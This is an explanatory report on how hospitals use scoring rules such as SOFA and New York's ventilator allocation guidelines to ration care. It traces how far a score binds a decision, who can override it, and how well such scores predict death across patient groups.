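# Scoring rules, machine decisions and human control in medical triage

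## How hospitals score and sort patients when care is scarce

Triage is the sorting of patients by urgency or expected benefit to decide who gets treatment first, or who gets it at all. Hospitals, ambulance services and transplant systems do much of this sorting with numerical scores, which clinicians or computers calculate from facts about the patient. A score usually only sets the order of a queue, but it can affect who survives when life-sustaining resources run short.

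Suppose two patients in the same hospital, Ames, 58, and Boyd, 61, have severe pneumonia. Both are breathing through tight masks that push in oxygen under pressure, and both are tiring. Each will soon need a breathing tube and a mechanical ventilator, a machine that takes over breathing. The hospital has only one ventilator left, and no nearby hospital can lend another.

Ventilators are the hardest case of scarcity because patients can die so soon after the decision. In *The Toughest Triage*, Truog, Mitchell and Daley (2020) pointed out that a patient whose breathing fails can usually be saved only within a short window, and that a patient who depends fully on a ventilator usually dies within minutes of losing it. They also estimated how many patients would need each machine in the coming pandemic. American hospitals had about 160,000 ventilators, counting basic models, and the national stockpile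 held another 8,900. Official estimates were that 2.4 to 21 million Americans would be hospitalized, and in Italy 10 to 25% of hospitalized patients had needed ventilation. That meant between 1.4 and 31 patients per machine. The range covers the whole pandemic, though, and the shortage would depend on how many people needed a ventilator at the same time, which nobody knew.

### Going first and going without

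The word *triage* comes from the French *trier*, to sort, which people once used of farm produce, as Aacharya, Gastmans and Denier (2011) note in *Emergency department triage*. Its medical use began with armies. Basu (2026), in *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, credits its best principle to Dominique-Jean Larrey, a French army surgeon of the 1790s who treated the most dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". *Ethical aspects of triage in civil and military contexts* instead traces triage to armies that sorted the wounded to preserve manpower and put the individual soldier's health second. Triage still aims both to help whoever needs it most and to send help where it will do the most good. These aims can conflict when there is only one ventilator, since the sickest patient may also be the least likely to survive on it.

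Ordinary triage decides the order in which patients are treated. An emergency nurse sends in a patient with chest pain before one with a sprained ankle, who is treated later. Under rationing triage, some patients go without care. *Ethical considerations in the allocation of critical care resources* describes the additional and most difficult part of triage in a pandemic that overwhelms intensive care as denying beds to some patients who might benefit and who would have been offered one in other circumstances.

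The line between ordinary triage and rationing triage is not perfectly clear, because ordinary triage can also leave people without care they need. Aacharya and colleagues cite a 1994 study of 106 people whom emergency staff turned away under triage guidelines. Thirty-five of them had good reason to be there, and four needed a hospital bed. The staff had wrongly thought their complaints were not emergencies. In rationing triage, a patient can go without care even when nobody makes such a mistake. Everyone can agree that Boyd needs the ventilator and might survive with it, and still give it to Ames.

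Staff may choose between Ames and Boyd before either is on a ventilator, which ethicists call ex-ante triage. They may also take a ventilator away from one patient to give it to a new arrival, which is ex-post triage. Most clinicians find this much harder than choosing beforehand. Truog, Mitchell and Daley observe that the usual justifications for withdrawing treatment do not apply, because the patient has not asked to stop and the treatment is not futile.

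Treating people in order of arrival, without scoring them, is also a sorting rule, and not obviously a fairer one. Anantham, Chai-Lim and colleagues (2020) object in *Operationalization of critical care triage during a pandemic surge* that it penalises people who fall ill later or have poorer access to a hospital, and that more people may die overall if life support does not go to those with the best prognosis.

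### Crisis standards of care

In the United States, the move from ordinary triage to rationing is supposed to be a formal step. Crisis standards of care are rules for treating patients when demand exceeds what a health system can supply. The term comes from the Institute of Medicine's *Guidance for Establishing Crisis Standards of Care for Use in Disaster Situations* (2009), written by a committee that advised the federal government. Under the committee's definition, reprinted in the Institute's *Crisis Standards of Care* (2010), a disaster must force a substantial change in the care a system can deliver, and a state government must formally declare that change. The declaration gives clinicians legal powers and protections when they allocate scarce resources.

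Hospitals reach that point gradually. At conventional capacity, space, staff and supplies match daily practice. At contingency capacity they differ from daily practice, but care is functionally equivalent, as when an anaesthesia machine replaces a ventilator. At crisis capacity, care is the best possible in the circumstances but falls below the usual standard. After a nightclub fire in Rhode Island in 2003, staff ventilated patients by hand in the hallways until aircraft could take them to regional burn centres. The situation was desperate, but the staff could still get patients to help elsewhere. The committee wanted hospitals to begin formal rationing only after they had used all their surge capacity, tried to conserve, reuse and substitute resources, asked the authorities for more, and established that transfer was impossible or would come too late.

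Officials also use figures to help decide when to move to crisis capacity, but the decision remains theirs. The NYC Health Department's *COVID-19 Pandemic Patient Surge* lists triggers that may indicate such a move, including fewer than 5% of ventilators free, no free intensive care bed, and more than 10% of staff off sick. The Institute of Medicine committee had found no evidence that any particular indicator predicted when to act, and no figure that should trigger action automatically, short of a sudden overwhelming event. Guidance for bedside decisions was patchier. In *Variation in Ventilator Allocation Guidelines by US State*, Piscitello, Kapania and colleagues (2020) found public guidance on allocating ventilators in only 26 states, and it varied widely.

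### Calculating SOFA

Many protocols for rationing hospital care use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) to compare patients. These include the New York guidelines that Han and Koch (2020) summarise in *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*. SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 (working normally) to 4 (failing badly), so the total runs from 0 to 24.

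| Organ system | Measurement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Oxygen ratio (mmHg) | 400 or more | under 400 | under 300 | under 200, with respiratory support | under 100, with respiratory support |
| Brain | Glasgow Coma Scale | 15 | 13–14 | 10–12 | 6–9 | under 6 |
| Circulation | Mean arterial pressure (mmHg), or drugs that raise it (micrograms per kg per minute) | 70 or more | under 70 | dopamine up to 5, or any dobutamine | dopamine over 5, or epinephrine or norepinephrine up to 0.1 | dopamine over 15, or epinephrine or norepinephrine over 0.1 |
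| Liver | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–5.9 | 6.0–11.9 | over 12.0 |
| Clotting | Platelets (thousands per microlitre) | 150 or more | under 150 | under 100 | under 50 | under 20 |
| Kidneys | Creatinine (mg/dl), or urine per day | under 1.2 | 1.2–1.9 | 2.0–3.4 | 3.5–4.9, or under 500 ml | over 5.0, or under 200 ml |

The oxygen ratio is the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood divided by the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes. It is usually between 350 and 450 in people with healthy lungs. The Glasgow Coma Scale grades consciousness, and a fully alert patient scores 15. Clinicians use the worst value from the past 24 hours for each organ, and if a value fits more than one column, they use the higher score.

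Ames has an arterial oxygen pressure of 66 mmHg while breathing 60% oxygen, which gives a ratio of 110 (66 ÷ 0.60). Boyd's pressure is 72 mmHg on the same 60%, which gives a ratio of 120. Here are the rest of their values.

| Organ system | Ames | Points | Boyd | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | ratio 110, on mask ventilation | 3 | ratio 120, on mask ventilation | 3 |
| Brain | fully alert, 15 | 0 | slightly confused, 14 | 1 |
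| Circulation | pressure 66, no drugs | 1 | norepinephrine at 0.08 | 3 |
| Liver | bilirubin 0.8 | 0 | bilirubin 1.0 | 0 |
| Clotting | platelets 140 | 1 | platelets 130 | 1 |
| Kidneys | creatinine 1.0 | 0 | creatinine 2.6 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **5** | | **10** |

Boyd needs the machine because of his lungs, which are if anything slightly better than Ames's. Boyd's total score is twice as high as Ames's because of his circulation, his kidneys and his mild confusion.

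A SOFA total depends on a fair amount of human judgement. Suppose Boyd has had chronic kidney disease for years and a creatinine of 2.6 is normal for him. He still gets 2 points, because the table doesn't account for a patient's usual value. He gets 3 points for circulation because a doctor decided to start norepinephrine; a colleague who waited an hour might have recorded a low pressure and given him 1 point. Without the respiratory support from their masks, both patients would get 2 points for their lungs instead of 3, even with the same oxygen ratios. According to *The SOFA score* (Lambden, Laterre and colleagues, 2019), the brain score is the least accurately measured of the six, partly because nobody can properly examine a sedated patient. Some researchers use the last value from before the breathing tube went in, and if there is none they often assume a normal 15.

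None of this was a serious problem in the SOFA score's original use. Lambden and colleagues trace the score to a 1994 consensus meeting that aimed to measure objectively how organ failure develops, both in groups of patients and in individuals. Its designers did not set out to predict who would die, though they accepted that any such measure must be associated with mortality. Vincent, Moreno and colleagues (1996) stated its purpose in the title of their paper, *The SOFA (Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) score to describe organ dysfunction/failure*. A revised version, SOFA-2, appeared in 2025. The score's use in allocating care came later. To decide where a ventilator will do the most good, doctors would want to know each patient's chance of surviving with it and without it, but SOFA measures only how sick each patient is now.

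Choosing between patients with totals of 5 and 10 also requires an allocation rule, which determines who gets the resource given the scores. If the lower total goes first, Ames gets the ventilator. If the sickest patient goes first, as in the emergency department, Boyd gets it. People also have to choose the cut-offs. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* compares three ways of dividing SOFA totals into priority tiers, all widely copied early in the pandemic.

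### Other scores, and the forms they take

Hospitals also use many tools other than SOFA to sort patients. Most emergency departments put arriving patients into one of five levels, each with a maximum wait that varies between scales. Aacharya and colleagues list a level 3 patient as due to be seen within 30 minutes on the Australasian scale and within 60 on the Manchester one. The American equivalent is the Emergency Severity Index. Basu reports an audit of 5.3 million visits in which nurses using it assigned the wrong level 32.2% of the time, mostly by overrating urgency, and underrated urgency in 3.3% of cases. On the wards, early-warning scores add up points for signs such as breathing rate, pulse and blood pressure, and a high total brings a doctor to the bedside. Transplant systems go furthest, using a computer to rank the candidates for each donated organ. An early-warning score can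 direct more attention to one patient without taking it from others, at least while there are enough doctors, whereas a transplant ranking always puts some patients ahead of others.

All of these are scoring rules, fixed procedures that turn facts about a patient into a number or category. The simplest form is a printed points table like the one above, but the same table can also run inside the electronic health record. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* describes two American hospitals that prepared to ration ventilators in the pandemic. In one, the record system calculated every patient's SOFA score automatically; in the other, medical students worked it out by hand each day. Automation reduces disagreement between human scorers, which is one reason Swedish researchers gave for writing the algorithm in *Automated Calculation of Sequential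 Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*. But automated scores still depend on conventions. Researchers commonly count a missing value as 0, for instance, so a blood test that nobody ordered affects the score the same way as a healthy result.

The remaining form is a model trained on past patients, such as the one in *ICU mortality prediction via multimodal learning on MIMIC-IV clinical data*, which predicts deaths in intensive care from hospital records. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights until its predictions fit what happened to earlier patients, so no committee decides that a creatinine of 2.6 is worth 2 points. The designers still choose which records to use and which outcome to predict. Boyd's doctor can point to the row of the SOFA table that gave Boyd 2 points, but a trained model may have no such row.

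How a hospital calculates a patient's score does not determine how much the score decides. Staff can follow a paper points table to the letter or ignore a sophisticated trained model, so using a paper table does not necessarily leave doctors with more control.

Suppose this hospital gives priority to the patient with the lower score. A nurse drew the blood, software added up the scores, and a committee that never met either patient wrote the rule some years ago. A triage officer, a clinician who is treating neither patient, sees that Ames scored 5 and the other patient scored 10, and gives Ames the ventilator. If the score determines who gets the ventilator, who or what made the decision?

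## The steps from a score to a withheld ventilator

Several things have to happen before a SOFA total leaves Boyd without a ventilator, and saying that the score decided runs them together. *Measurement* records a fact about the patient, such as a creatinine of 2.6 or a total of 10. *Prediction* is a claim about the future, for instance that patients with a total of 10 die more often than those with a total of 5. A *priority band* is a group of patients whose claims the hospital treats as equal, such as everyone with a total from 8 to 11. The *allocation rule* sets the cut-offs between bands, the order in which bands get ventilators, and the way to choose within a band. An *order* applies the rule to a particular person, as when the triage officer tells staff to give the ventilator to Ames. The *act* is the staff passing a breathing tube into Ames's windpipe and leaving Boyd on the mask.

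Each step can happen without the next. SOFA's designers wanted only the measurement. In *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation*, two hospitals scored their patients to test whether their new policy was workable, and went no further than ranking them. A nurse can refuse to carry out a triage officer's order. People most often skip prediction, because a hospital can go straight from a total score to a band without estimating Boyd's chance of survival.

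### How firmly a score binds

Suppose five hospitals with different policies receive the same two totals. In the first, the score informs the decision. The totals are in the patients' records, and the doctor weighs them along with everything else. In the second, the score recommends. The screen also shows a suggestion to give the ventilator to Ames, but nothing happens until a doctor chooses. In the third, the score sets a default, so Ames gets the ventilator unless the doctor picks Boyd, for any reason. In the fourth, the score is binding, and only a designated person can override the result, on certain grounds. In the fifth, the score triggers the act. The ventilator is in a locked cabinet that opens only when staff scan the wristband of the patient with the lower total, and nobody has to give an order.

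Placing a real policy on this scale requires knowing what happens if nobody intervenes, who may intervene, and on what grounds. A recommendation and a default work in much the same way while the doctor is paying attention. If the doctor is busy with a cardiac arrest, the recommendation leaves the ventilator unused, while the default sends it to Ames. The scale describes policies as written, and in practice a recommendation that every doctor accepts without checking is effectively binding.

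### New York's protocol

The most detailed American example is the New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015). The Task Force, a state advisory body of doctors, lawyers, ethicists and clergy, wrote them for an influenza pandemic. It estimated that a pandemic like that of 1918 would leave the state 15,783 ventilators short in the worst week, though it thought this figure was probably too high. Its goal was to save the most lives, and it counted a life as saved if the patient survived the immediate illness, regardless of how long they lived afterward.

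The treating doctor first looks for exclusion criteria, which are conditions that cause immediate or near-immediate death even with aggressive treatment. The list for adults includes certain cardiac arrests (such as unwitnessed or recurrent ones), low blood pressure that no treatment corrects, a brain injury that leaves no movement in response to pain, burns with a 10% or lower chance of survival, and any other condition that is equally deadly. A 2007 draft had also excluded patients on kidney dialysis and patients with spreading cancer and a poor prognosis. The Task Force dropped dialysis because it does not predict imminent death, and the cancer criterion because doctors could interpret "poor prognosis" in too many ways.

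The treating doctor then calculates the SOFA total and sends the data to a triage officer or committee, who assigns a colour. Patients who get a ventilator begin a time trial, a set period after which the doctor rescores them and they may lose the ventilator. Official assessments take place after 48 and 120 hours, and then every 48 hours.

| Colour | First assessment | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
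|---|---|---|---|
| Red: first in line | 7 or less, or only one organ failing | 7 or less and falling; if the patient started in yellow, 11 or less and falling | 7 or less and still falling clearly |
| Yellow: only if ventilators remain | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, down by under 3 points in 72 hours |
| Blue: no ventilator | over 11, or an exclusion criterion | over 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged, or an exclusion criterion | over 11, or 7 or less and unchanged, or an exclusion criterion |
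| Green: no need for one | no significant organ failure | coming off the ventilator | coming off the ventilator |

Several patients may be red when one ventilator comes free. The triage officer cannot choose a patient with a total of 5 over one with a total of 6, because the Task Force did not think a one-point difference reflected a real difference in the chance of survival. The choice is made by lottery instead, except that a patient aged 17 or under goes ahead of an adult.

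If a red patient arrives and every ventilator is in use, the officer can take one from a blue patient, or from a yellow patient if there are no blue ones. A lottery again decides between patients of the same colour. The officer can do this only after an official assessment or when a patient develops an exclusion criterion. Nobody takes a ventilator from a red patient, and a patient who fails a time trial keeps the machine if no eligible patient is waiting.

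In 2006, two physicians, Hick and O'Laughlin, proposed that a hospital could take a ventilator from a stable or even improving patient whenever someone with a better prognosis needed it. The Task Force rejected this harsher scheme, arguing that doctors could no longer care for patients as individuals if each patient's treatment depended on who arrived next.

### Ames and Boyd under the protocol

Neither patient meets an exclusion criterion. Ames, with a total of 5, is red. Boyd, with 10, is yellow, and gets a ventilator only if one is left after all the red patients have theirs. Ames gets the last machine. Boyd stays on the mask, and staff ease his symptoms with palliative care and reassess him if another ventilator comes free. If a third patient, Cole, had also been waiting, with a total of 7, Cole would have been red too, and a lottery would have chosen between Cole and Ames. With a total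 of 8, Cole would have been yellow, and Ames would have got the ventilator without a lottery.

Now suppose Cole arrives two days later instead, still with a total of 7, just as Ames's first time trial ends. Ames is now yellow because his or her total is still 5, while Cole, on a first assessment, is red. If no blue patient is on a ventilator and the lottery picks Ames from among the yellow ones, Ames loses the ventilator to Cole, who has more organ failure. The rules work this way because the Task Force wanted patients to show that the ventilator was helping them. It treated a good score that did not improve as grounds for giving someone else a turn.

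People can affect the result at every stage.

| Stage | Result for Ames and Boyd | Who can change it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the protocol | The rules apply at all | State officials decide when the shortage is bad enough; a hospital can decline to follow guidelines that are voluntary |
| Exclusion | Neither is excluded | The treating doctor judges whether some unlisted condition is equally deadly |
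| Measurement | 5 and 10 | The treating doctor's choice of tests, drugs and timing moves the total |
| Band | Red and yellow | The triage officer assigns the colour, and has to fill gaps in the charts |
| Order | Ames gets the ventilator | The triage officer can withdraw from the case because of a conflict of interest, and another clinician then applies the same rule |
| Act | Staff connect Ames and not Boyd | Ames can decline; staff can refuse |
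| Review | The order stands | Boyd's family or doctor can appeal, but only over how staff applied the rule |

Most of these are not overrides, because they don't depart from what the score indicates. The treating doctor can change the score itself while following the rules exactly. If Boyd's doctor had delayed the norepinephrine by an hour, Boyd would have scored 8, still yellow. If the laboratory had also been late with his creatinine result and the software had counted it as 0, he would have scored 6, which would have made him red and put him in a lottery with Ames.

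The charts also have gaps. Suppose Boyd gets a ventilator after all, and his total falls from 10 to 9 after 48 hours and to 8 after 120. At the second assessment he is red because his score is falling. At the third he fits no row, because the 120-hour chart doesn't cover a total between 8 and 11. Han and Koch, two of the staff who worked on the guidelines, explained that a red patient should have a total of 7 or less by then, so Boyd would presumably lose his priority, but the triage officer would have to work that out.

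Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating crisis triage*, found a different limit when they turned several protocols into code to test them on patient records. They could not program New York's catch-all exclusion, or its exclusion for low blood pressure that no treatment corrects, and marked both "unable to operationalize". A clinician has to judge those cases at the bedside, so fully automating the protocol would mean changing it.

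An appeal by Boyd's family could correct a mistake in adding up his score, but it could not succeed by arguing that his chances are better than the score suggests. The Task Force considered letting people appeal any decision before staff carried it out, which protects patients best, but it feared that the appeals would overwhelm a hospital already short of staff. It chose a hybrid system instead. Families and doctors can appeal immediately over a procedural or technical error, such as an officer ignoring one of the clinical criteria, and reviewers later check all the cases to see whether staff followed the rules.

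The score binds some parties more firmly than others. New York's guidelines do not bind hospitals, because the state issued them as voluntary guidance that it could revise as knowledge changed. In a hospital that adopts them, the result binds Boyd's treating doctor, who can supply data and appeal over procedure but cannot give Boyd the machine. The triage officer's position is less clear. The charts read like instructions, yet the Task Force also wrote that treatment decisions should rest on the individual patient and consider all relevant clinical factors. If that allows the officer to move Boyd up a colour because of something the score misses, the score is closer to a default for the officer. The rest of the document suggests that the officer may not do this, since the Task Force rejected clinical judgment as the main way of allocating ventilators to adults, partly because it would vary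 from doctor to doctor.

### What people decided beforehand

The Task Force defended SOFA as a measure calculated from clinical facts, not personal values. That is more or less true of how the score is added up, but someone had to choose what to use the total for, and it was used differently in other protocols.

New Jersey's Department of Health published its policy in April 2020. Seton Hall Law School's *Understanding New Jersey's Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* explains that the state adapted it from a University of Pittsburgh model. The policy converts the SOFA total into 1 to 4 points, then adds 2 points for a major long-term illness that substantially shortens life, or 4 for one that will probably kill the patient within a year. Patients with fewer points go first.

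Suppose that Ames also has heart failure, so advanced that death within a year is likely. In New York this matters only if it raises Ames's SOFA total, so at the same total Ames still goes first. In New Jersey, the same measurements give Ames 1 point for a SOFA total of 5 and 4 for the heart failure, or 5 points in all. Boyd gets 3 points for his SOFA total of 10 and none for long-term illness, so he gets the ventilator. If Boyd has had kidney disease for years, a hospital might count that as a major illness and give him 2 more points, which would produce a tie. The policy did not specify exactly which conditions qualified, so hospitals had to decide.

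Supporters of counting life-years argue that a ventilator does more good if it gives one patient 20 more years than if it gives another six months. The Task Force replied that doctors' biases and opinions about quality of life affect their estimates of long-term survival. Another worry is that counting chronic illness can unfairly penalise people twice, because poverty and poor access to care make it more likely. The disagreement is partly about how well doctors can predict survival, but better predictions would not settle it. Someone could be certain that Ames will die within a year and still think Ames has as strong a claim to that year as Boyd has to 20.

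Protocols differ even among those that do count long-term illness. Walsh and colleagues set out how each one they simulated treats heart failure with symptoms even at rest:

| Protocol | Effect of severe heart failure |
|---|---|
| New York | None by itself |
| Maryland | 4 points added |
| Pennsylvania | 4 points added, if the patient is also frail |
| University of California | 2 points added, or 4 at the most advanced stage |
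| Saskatchewan | Lowest priority; a ventilator only if some are left over |

Cut-offs involve choices too. The Task Force used broad bands because it conceded that no scoring system could reliably make fine distinctions between similar patients, but it still had to decide where each band began and ended. The length of a time trial is a more obvious trade-off. Trials of 24 hours would give more patients a chance on the ventilator, but would also remove it from more people, some of whom would have recovered with more time. The Task Force chose 48 and 120 hours because it expected a patient with severe influenza to benefit within that time. Covid-19 patients typically needed 10 to 14 days on a ventilator, as Han and Koch pointed out in July 2020, so a patient rescored at 120 hours would have been at most halfway through a normal recovery. Han and Koch advised against keeping strictly to the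 guidelines' schedule.

When medical evidence can't separate two patients, the choice of tie-breaker depends on values. New York favors children because the public strongly wants to save them. It refused to favor health workers because its Task Force reasoned that a nurse sick enough to need a ventilator would be unlikely to return to work in time to help. The Task Force's clinical advisers also disliked how it would look for people in medicine to give themselves priority. Colorado did include essential workers in its tie-breakers, according to *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19*, a paper from the National Academy of Medicine, while Minnesota considered doing so and decided against it. One member of New York's Task Force, the bioethicist Adrienne Asch, would have used a lottery from the start, because a lottery uses no facts about a patient that could bias the decision.

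Even New York's Task Force did not always put saving the most lives first. About 1,900 ventilators were in nursing homes and chronic care facilities, where some residents depend on them permanently. The Task Force acknowledged that more people might survive if hospitals could reassign those ventilators, but it refused to allow this because it would have sacrificed disabled people to save others. It applied the protocol to these residents if they came to a hospital, a rule that disabled New Yorkers later challenged in court. A resident with the worst possible lung score, 4, could score 3 more points and still be in the red band.

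### Taking the decision from the treating doctor

In New York, the triage officer sees only patients' data, should not know whose data they are, and has no contact with anyone the decision affects. The Task Force gave several reasons for this separation. Boyd's doctor has a duty to Boyd and cannot advocate for him while also deciding whether he gets a ventilator. One senior clinician who sees every case and knows how many ventilators are free will treat similar patients more consistently than many tired doctors deciding separately. The separation also spares doctors the distress of choosing against their own patients.

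The events of 2020 gave some support to the point about knowing how many machines are free. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* describes a clinician who was ready to withhold a ventilator because the hospital seemed to be running out. The state had just delivered several more, and someone told the clinician in time.

One objection to separation is that it takes the decision away from the person who knows the patient. Boyd's doctor may know that his kidney result is normal for him, and may have noticed that he looks much better than he did this morning. The officer sees only the points. The doctor could in principle pass this on, but the SOFA chart has no space for it. An officer who disregarded it would not be ignoring any listed criterion, so the omission does not look like a ground for appeal.

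New York's rules for children suggest that hospitals can separate the two roles without losing this knowledge. For patients aged 17 and under, the Task Force did not use SOFA. The treating doctor judges the child's risk of dying from the whole clinical picture, and the triage officer then assigns a colour from that judgment. Who decides is therefore a separate question from whether they use a score or a doctor's assessment. The drawback of using a doctor's assessment is that a doctor whose duty is to fight for the patient also supplies the judgment that determines the patient's priority, and may be tempted to be too optimistic. A SOFA score is harder, though not impossible, to skew in this way.

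Critics have also raised practical objections to the triage team. *Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* reports concerns that the model was too rigid for fast-changing conditions and that its appeals would never work in time. It recommends giving clinicians rapid access to experts who know the state of the whole hospital and region, with scores as one part of an individual assessment. It keeps a version of the separation for the gravest cases, recommending that no single clinician make a triage decision that will probably end in death and that more than one expert agree before staff take a ventilator from one patient for another. Hospitals in San Diego County tried to bring more relevant knowledge into the triage role. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* lists "experience in care of the patient being triaged" among the qualities they wanted in a triage officer. This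 probably means experience with that kind of illness, not with the individual patient, so Boyd's triage officer might be a lung specialist who has never met him.

### Where hospitals used these protocols

At least one hospital has used this kind of triage, though not for ventilators. When Superstorm Sandy hit New York City in 2012, staff at Bellevue Hospital expected to lose power within two hours. They adapted the Ontario pandemic plan on which New York's protocol is based, and a triage committee had to select six intensive care patients to get electricity from a backup generator. The Task Force mentions this in a footnote but describes its own protocol as untested in real conditions.

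Only two states, Arizona and New Mexico, formally activated crisis standards of care in 2020, according to *Scarce Medical Resources Caused by COVID-19 Lead to Difficult Allocation Decisions*, from ASTHO, the association of state health officials. Both let hospitals decide whether to ration ventilators, and apparently none rationed them under the protocols. Han and Koch wrote that July that no state or hospital had officially needed to use SOFA to allocate ventilators. New York's hospitals got through the spring surge without the state putting its guidelines into force. Evidence of what the guidelines would have done there comes only from computer reconstructions such as *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline*, which applied them to the records of patients from that surge.

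*Crisis Standards of Care and COVID-19* nevertheless reports many cases, described by clinicians in confidence, in which doctors quietly decided not to offer a ventilator to a patient who would normally have been offered one. Some relied on early figures, later found to be too pessimistic, suggesting that almost all elderly patients died. Others believed that their hospital was short of machines. Some described the treatment as futile when the real reason was scarcity. These accounts are anonymous and nobody has counted the cases, but they are the best evidence that American patients went without ventilators in 2020 because of triage. In these cases, individual doctors made the choice without a protocol, a triage officer or any review.

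Formal activations became more serious in the autumn of 2021, during the Delta wave. Kootenai Health, a hospital in northern Idaho, asked the state to activate its crisis plan for rationing ventilators, intensive care beds and staff time, Boise State Public Radio (2021) reported. *Stretched to the limits, Idaho health experts enact 'crisis care standards'* (Boone, 2021) reports that the state activated the plan on 6 September and told the public the next morning. It was the first time Idaho had used the plan. Ten days later the state extended the standards to all of Idaho, according to the American Hospital Association's *As Idaho Activates Crisis Standards of Care*. By then individual hospital systems in Alaska and Montana had adopted similar rules, the Moscow-Pullman Daily News (2021) reported.

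On 2 October Alaska activated its own standards for 20 facilities. Its largest hospital, Providence Alaska Medical Center, had begun using a triage team to make rationing decisions, according to the Advisory Board (2021), a health care research company. That is the closest any of these places is known to have come during the pandemic to following every step from a score to a withheld ventilator. A triage team may decide which patients to accept from a rural hospital or who gets the next intensive care bed, with or without a score. It is unclear whether anyone in Idaho or Alaska went without a ventilator because of a SOFA total.

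## How well the scores predict death, and for whom

Giving Ames the last ventilator makes sense only if patients with a SOFA total of 5 survive more often than patients with a total of 10, and on average they do. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 admissions to intensive care at 118 American hospitals, mostly from before the pandemic rules took their current form. About 5% of the patients whose totals would have put them in New York's red band died in hospital, compared with 21% in the yellow band and 50% in the blue.

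The bands are in the right order, but half of the patients in the blue band survived with ordinary care. The records also cover all intensive care patients, only about a third of whom were on ventilators. A triage officer would be choosing among people who all need a ventilator, perhaps all with the same disease, and a score that predicts death well across all intensive care patients may not do so within that group.

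### Ranking patients and estimating their risk

Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients. Suppose five patients need ventilators. Three survive, with totals of 4, 6 and 9, and two die, with totals of 7 and 12. There are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and in five of them the patient who died had the higher total. The exception is the pair with 7 and 9. The fraction of correctly ranked pairs, here 0.83, is called the area under the curve, or AUC. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random ranking has an AUC of 0.5 on average.

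Calibration is how well the predicted risk matches what happens. To get a risk from a SOFA total, researchers fit a formula that converts each total into a chance of dying. Suppose the formula gives 20% for a total of 9, and 100 patients arrive with that total. If about 20 die, the formula is well calibrated for that total. Now suppose 14 of the 20 deaths are among the 50 older patients and 6 are among the 50 younger ones. The formula is still right about the whole group, but it gave every patient a 20% risk when 28% of the older patients and 12% of the younger ones died.

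A score can have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities* reports that APACHE IVa, a more elaborate intensive care score, had an AUC between 0.86 and 0.89 in every ethnic group. But *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* describes a study of 166,751 patients in which APACHE IVa, SOFA and a third score all predicted too many deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

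If the same total score means the same risk of death for everyone in the queue, a triage officer needs only the ranking, because the job is to choose between patients and not to quote anyone's odds. If the same total means a lower risk for some people, they can wait behind patients who are no more likely to survive.

### How well SOFA ranks patients who need life support

Across intensive care, SOFA ranks patients by risk of death fairly well. Ranzani, Singer and colleagues (2025) put its AUC at 0.77 in *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score*. Their data included patients recovering from planned surgery and patients close to death, and it isn't hard to rank people who differ that much.

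The scores are much worse at predicting death among the patients a pandemic would bring. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, studied 7,660 adults who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals in the first two years of the pandemic. They chose the sample so that 90% of admissions involved Covid-19, and none of the hospitals had run out of ventilators. They fitted their formulas to patients from the Chicago area and tested them on patients from around St. Louis, where SOFA's AUC was 0.54. When they sorted the totals into New York's three bands, the AUC fell to 0.51, barely better than chance.

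SOFA did somewhat better in the Chicago hospitals, at 0.61, or 0.57 when the scores were grouped into bands. Staff around St. Louis had recorded the worst possible brain score more often, so part of the gap may come from how hospitals fill in their records. A triage officer would be using the same records, so this explanation does little to make the score more reliable for triage.

Age predicted death from Covid-19 better than the SOFA score did in two American studies. In *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality*, which covered 2,648 people admitted with Covid-19 to a health system in the northeastern United States, age alone had an AUC of 0.795, significantly better than SOFA. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* describes the same pattern among 15,112 patients at 86 American centres, using SOFA totals from before intubation. One explanation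 is that Covid-19 mostly attacks the lungs, so patients whose lungs are failing but whose other organs mostly work will have similar SOFA totals.

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction* reports a very different result, an AUC of 0.883 for 320 patients with severe Covid-19 at Henry Ford Hospital. Only 111 of them needed a breathing tube, so the group probably included many who were less sick. The sample is also small compared with 15,112.

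SOFA was also badly calibrated by age. In the St. Louis hospitals, patients under 40 had an average score of 6.25 and a predicted risk of death of 13%, but only 5% died. Patients over 80 had a lower average score, 5.30, and a predicted risk of 14%, but 31% died. A hospital that sorted these patients by SOFA would tend to put the older group first, although its patients died about six times as often.

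### Errors near a cut-off

A small measurement error can change a patient's triage category, but only if the patient's score is near a cut-off. Suppose one of the points in Cole's total of 7 comes from a creatinine of 1.9 mg/dl. If the laboratory had reported 2.0, Cole would have been yellow instead of red. Two blood samples from the same person can easily differ by that much. The same error would not change the category of someone whose total went from 3 to 4.

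The choice of cut-off affects far more people than laboratory errors do. The top priority band ends at a score of 5 in the Pennsylvania system that Miller and colleagues examined, at 7 in New York's and at 8 in Maryland's. Based on SOFA alone, 68% of admissions fell in Pennsylvania's top band and 88% in Maryland's, so one patient in five would have had top priority in Maryland but not in Pennsylvania.

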